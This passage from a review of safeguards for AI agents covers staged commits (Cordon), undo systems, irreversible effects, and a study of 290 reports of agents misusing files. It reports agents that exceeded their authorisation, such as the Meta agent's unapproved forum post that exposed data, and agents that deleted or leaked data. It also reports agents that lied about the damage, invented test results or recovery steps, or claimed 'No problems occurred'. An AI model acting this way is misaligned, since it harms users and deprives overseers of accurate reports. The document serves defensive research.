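T is the task, and Cₜ combines the constraints set by what the user currently wants, the agent's permissions, and the system's policy. E is the outgoing effects, and W and D are the files the agent has written and deleted. A task can commit only if it satisfies Cₜ, it has sent nothing out yet, and Cordon can still restore the files.

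Checking the whole task matters because steps that each seem reasonable can together cause harm. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message for the team. The message may reveal the key. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the exact key will miss it if the summary has changed its form, but Cordon's record shows that the message came from a file containing a secret.

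Chen and colleagues also argue more generally that any safeguard uses information about only part of what an agent has done, so it can't distinguish a harmful course of action from a harmless one if the two are identical in that part. This is why access limits fail on the misdirected email. A permission check treats an email to the boss and an email to a stranger as the same "send" action.

The test of Cordon used 45 workflows that each led to a rule-breaking effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. Without safeguards, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 before commit, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent had permission to work. A sandbox would allow that, but Cordon counted the pending deletions and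 discarded them because they exceeded a set threshold. A similar threshold might well have caught the 48,000 files.

The perfect score deserves some caution because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon can detect, and built the competing defences themselves as simplified versions of existing approaches. The risks were also ones that a rule can describe in advance. An email to the wrong colleague might break no rule if it contains nothing marked as secret and the agent has permission to write to that colleague. Cordon could hold the message, but a person would have to notice the mistake.

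Staging therefore requires users to check an action before it takes effect, which GoEX set out to avoid. This check is better than approving each command, because the reviewer sees a finished message instead of the code that would send it. But users with approval fatigue may also approve a staged email without reading it. One setting in the Cordon test approved every request. It produced 45 approvals across the 45 workflows and lengthened the average task from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds. A real reviewer who read each request would presumably take longer.

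Cordon doesn't seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, it scored 100% both ways. In all 15 trials in which a scripted agent made a mistake, Cordon restored the workspace well enough for the work to continue. Git's ordinary restore command never did, because it left behind files that Git wasn't tracking.

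These protections cover only actions that pass through the runtime. Cordon refuses tools whose effects it can't monitor, or records that those effects escaped its control. By default it blocks network access for shell commands, which would have stopped the request that deleted the PocketOS database unless the task had permission to contact Railway. Once Cordon releases an effect, it can record it and help compensate for it, but can't take it back.

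In some tasks, one action also has to take effect before the agent can prepare the next. If an agent has to book a flight and then email the booking reference to a hotel, it can't write the email until the airline returns the reference. The runtime has to release the booking first, so someone must either approve it midway through the task or let it go through unchecked.

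## Effects that cannot be reversed

Once a runtime has released an effect, the chance of reversing it depends partly on who is trying. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the runtime can't restore the earlier state on its own. By that definition, the deletion at PocketOS was irreversible, even though the hosting company later recovered the data. Some effects can't be reversed by anyone, for several reasons.

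### Why undo fails

Disclosure is the plainest example of an effect that cannot be reversed, since deleting a message doesn't remove what the recipient has read. A leaked password is a little easier to deal with than a leaked medical history, because only the password can be replaced.

Disclosure can also begin before the agent sends anything. Reading a file changes nothing on the disk, so Zhai, Li and Wang put it in their most harmless class. But if an outside company runs the model, the contents leave the user's computer as soon as the agent reads them. Staging can't prevent this, so if a program tries to read a login key in the user's home directory, YoloFS by default blocks the attempt until the user decides whether to allow it.

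People may also act on a message before anyone deletes it. Mann, in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, reported in March 2026 that a Meta engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the agent posted an answer on an internal forum without authorisation, and a second employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, employees could access company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. GoEX might have deleted the agent's post with a single call, but the data would have remained exposed, because the second employee had exposed it by following the advice.

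Physical harm has no inverse. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that operates a robot, and suggest preventing such harm or compensating for it. Agents may already be close to this kind of work. One group of tool calls that Anthropic sampled, which may have been simulated, involved moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Claude gave the group an average risk score of 4.8 out of 10. Returning a container to its shelf reverses taking it down only if nothing spilled on the way.

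Delay can turn a reversible action into an irreversible one. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback arrives late, a system may build further state on an error. Suppose an agent enters the wrong exchange rate in a company's accounts on Monday. One edit can correct it that day. By Friday, the company has sent invoices, customers have paid them, and a manager has set next month's budget. Correcting the rate then does not undo any of these.

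*A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* describes an extreme version of this, called the domino effect, in groups of programs that exchange messages. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, then fails and returns to a state it saved before sending. B now holds a message that A, in its restored state, has not yet sent, so B has to go back too, which may cancel a message that B sent to program C. In the worst case, every program returns to its starting point and all the work is lost. Programs can avoid this by coordinating when they save, but a company's customers and suppliers have no such arrangement.

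Someone who discovers an old error at least needs to know what depends on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, recommends that a system link every action to the stored records that justified it. Whoever found the wrong exchange rate could then trace it to the invoices that need correcting, instead of searching through everything the agent did that week.

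### Restoring the agent but not the world

An undo can also cause new harm. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, then crashes, and the runtime restores it to a state saved before the payment. The money has gone, but the agent has no memory of paying, so it may pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that restored agents repeated a payment in 10 of 10 trials, compared with 0 of 10 without a restore.

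The underlying difficulty is much older than language models. Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed. So before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Computer scientists call this the output commit problem.

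One classic solution is to log the unpredictable events a program encounters, such as incoming messages. After a failure, the program replays the log to return to the state in which it had already sent its output. This works only if the program always responds to the same events in the same way. A language model may write a different tool call from the same starting point, so the runtime also needs a record of what it has sent and what came back, kept outside the state it restores.

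A cash machine's software has to record correctly that it paid out. An agent's runtime also has to find out whether the user wanted the payment, and saving the state more carefully doesn't help with that. Cordon's outbox addresses this with an old remedy, delaying output, but the delay may now last as long as a person takes to read a message.

### A study of 290 reports

The study behind YoloFS provides the most detailed evidence on how often damage proves permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 agent products, most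 often Claude Code (97 reports) and OpenAI's Codex (61).

They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of how an attacker could cause harm, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. Their figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and demonstrations:

| Aspect | Share of cases where the answer was known |
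|---|---|
| What the agent did | Overwrote or otherwise wrote data 44%, deleted 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Recovery | Easy 31%, possible with substantial effort 29%, impossible 40% |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on unaware 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, lied about it 11% |
| User's awareness | Noticed immediately 83%, noticed later 10%, did not notice 8% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

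In 40% of cases, the user couldn't recover everything. In 23% they lost everything affected, such as personal files with no backup, and in 17% they lost part of it, such as work they hadn't committed to Git. When recovery was easy, a single Git command was sometimes enough. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the agent's project to system files, personal files or secrets. An undo that covers only the project folder would not have reversed that part of the damage.

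This is much worse than the result from the collection of 3,607 complaints described earlier, in which a model rated only 3.4% as irreversible or critical. That collection covered every kind of misbehaviour, most of it not destructive, whereas Zhong and colleagues looked only for misuse of files. People are also more likely to write a public report when they can't fix the problem themselves, so 40% is probably too high for file accidents in general.

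Many of the permanent losses were probably avoidable. Leaks made up 17% of operations, so even if every leak was unrecoverable, they would account for less than half of the 40%. The other permanent losses must have been overwritten or deleted data, which a filesystem that stages changes could usually have restored. This estimate is rough because each row of the table leaves out a different set of unknown cases.

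### Whether anyone notices in time

GoEX relies on a person noticing a bad result while there is still time to act. In the study, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately and 8% remained unaware of it. The true share of unnoticed harm is likely to be higher, because people who never notice harm don't report it. The 8% appear in the study only because security researchers reported those cases, which typically involved silent leaks of credentials. The share may be much higher for leaks, since they leave the user's files unchanged.

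The 10% who noticed late illustrate a different problem. Zhong and colleagues observe that users may not notice deleted code, especially when the deletion makes error messages disappear. A user who judges the result by whether the errors are gone will mistake the deletion for a successful fix.

The user also can't count on the agent to report damage. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Some agents lied by making up test results, and one invented steps for recovering the data. Many of these incidents involve older models, and newer ones may do better, but a runtime that lists the changed files doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

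Users who notice a problem immediately may still be unable to reverse it. If there is no saved copy, a deletion has to be caught before it happens. About 18% of users noticed problems late or never, while 40% of cases were unrecoverable. If both figures describe the same cases, in at least 22% of them the user noticed at once and still couldn't recover everything.

Supervision also seems to be lightest where errors are hardest to spot. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. It adds that an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerably more effort to check than software, which is relatively easy to test. A wrong clause in a contract, for example, could go unnoticed until there is a dispute.

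### Eight calls in a thousand

The 40% is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because Zhong and colleagues counted only reported cases of harm, while Anthropic counted all calls, nearly all of which presumably did no harm. Suppose agents make a million calls, of which about 8,000 are irreversible, mostly emails and other actions that the user wanted. If 100 calls damage files and the owners can't recover the files in 40 cases, those cases are 40% of the harmful calls but 0.004% of all calls.

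The two figures also measure permanence differently. Anthropic had Claude judge whether an action looked irreversible, while Zhong and colleagues recorded whether users could get their data back. Better undo tools can therefore lower the 40% while barely changing the 0.8%.

For an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day, the 0.8% comes to

1,000 × 0.008 = 8 irreversible calls.

At 30 seconds each, a person could approve the eight irreversible actions in four minutes, whereas approving all 1,000 would take more than eight hours. It therefore seems sensible for the user to check those eight in advance and rely on undo for the other 992. However, an agent that answers customers' emails might take hundreds of irreversible actions a day.

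The runtime also has to recognise the eight irreversible calls. Suppose a filter catches 90% of irreversible calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Each day it would stop about 7 irreversible calls and 50 reversible ones, so only about one in eight of the requests sent to the user would concern an irreversible call. Slightly less than one irreversible call a day would go through unchecked. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.4%, the rate at which Anthropic's auto mode blocked harmless calls, the user would get about 11 requests a day. Auto mode has a different task, detecting agents that overstep their instructions, but its result suggests that a false alarm rate this low may be achievable.

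Metere proposes that the runtime avoid guessing by treating a change as reversible only if it goes through a buffer that the runtime can roll back. Sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from someone else's server would count as irreversible. This rule errs on the side of safety, and nobody has to label hundreds of tools by hand, which Waghmare and Sufi found difficult. However, it would flag more than eight calls in a thousand, because many changes to outside services are easy to reverse, but not by the runtime alone.

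Metere doubts that people can approve every irreversible call, arguing that approval fatigue will set in at "any non-trivial scale". Metere offers no measurements, but the worry is plausible, since someone in charge of 100 such agents would face 800 requests a day, or nearly seven hours of reading. Metere proposes testing an agent's "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs, before the agent uses them. If a skill passes, the agent could then take the irreversible actions declared in that skill without asking for approval each time.

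That would suit an agent that sends the same kind of reminder every morning, but like other broad permissions, it would do little to prevent the misdirected email.

### Who pays for undo

Some irreversible actions could become reversible if other people agreed to bear the burden. Chan and colleagues call such reversals rollbacks and cite GoEX as an example of the technology. They note that society already has some rollbacks. Banks void fraudulent transactions, social media companies take down posts, and US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. These reversals depend on institutions that can order or carry out a correction afterward, which a runtime on the user's computer can't do.

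Suppose an agent orders 40 office chairs instead of 4. If the shop takes back the extra 36 for a full refund, the customer's problem is solved, but the shop has paid to deliver and collect them and may have turned away other buyers. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist rollbacks partly because unpredictable cancellations make it harder to forecast demand. Reviewing the requests also takes human or AI labour. They suggest that, if the benefits outweigh these costs, governments could encourage the adoption of rollbacks, as US legislation did for card disputes.

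Existing rules for card disputes may not cover the chairs. The customer chose the agent and gave it permission to buy, so the order was a mistake and not obviously fraud. A rule that treated such orders as fraud would make the shop or bank pay for the customer's poor supervision of the agent.

Chan and colleagues say that undo can create a moral hazard, a situation in which people take less care because someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. If undo is always available, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents. This is a problem for GoEX because a dependable undo could make users check less often or later, when more work already depends on the mistake. Chan and colleagues have no data on how large the effect would be.

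Chan and colleagues suggest insurance, with rollbacks available only to users who pay a premium, a deductible or a share of each loss. A customer who had to pay the first 50 dollars of every reversed order would have a reason to check the quantity, but one mistake would not ruin them. They also ask whether access to rollbacks should depend on how reliable the agent is. That could give developers a commercial reason to reduce errors, provided someone can measure reliability in a way that developers can't easily game.

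Chan and colleagues argue that rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them, unlike a communication protocol, which both sides must share. This is true when a company is correcting its own records. For example, it can reverse a wrong change to an employee's pay without outside agreement if it catches the mistake before payday. The argument applies much less to purchases and messages, where the other party has to cooperate.

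Research on undo is sparse, at least for agents with lasting memory. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed in June 2026, only 27 offered any rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues present the counts as rough estimates, but they searched specifically for work on rollback, so their search probably didn't cause the shortage. The 27 works cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. They judge the last kind to be the rarest.
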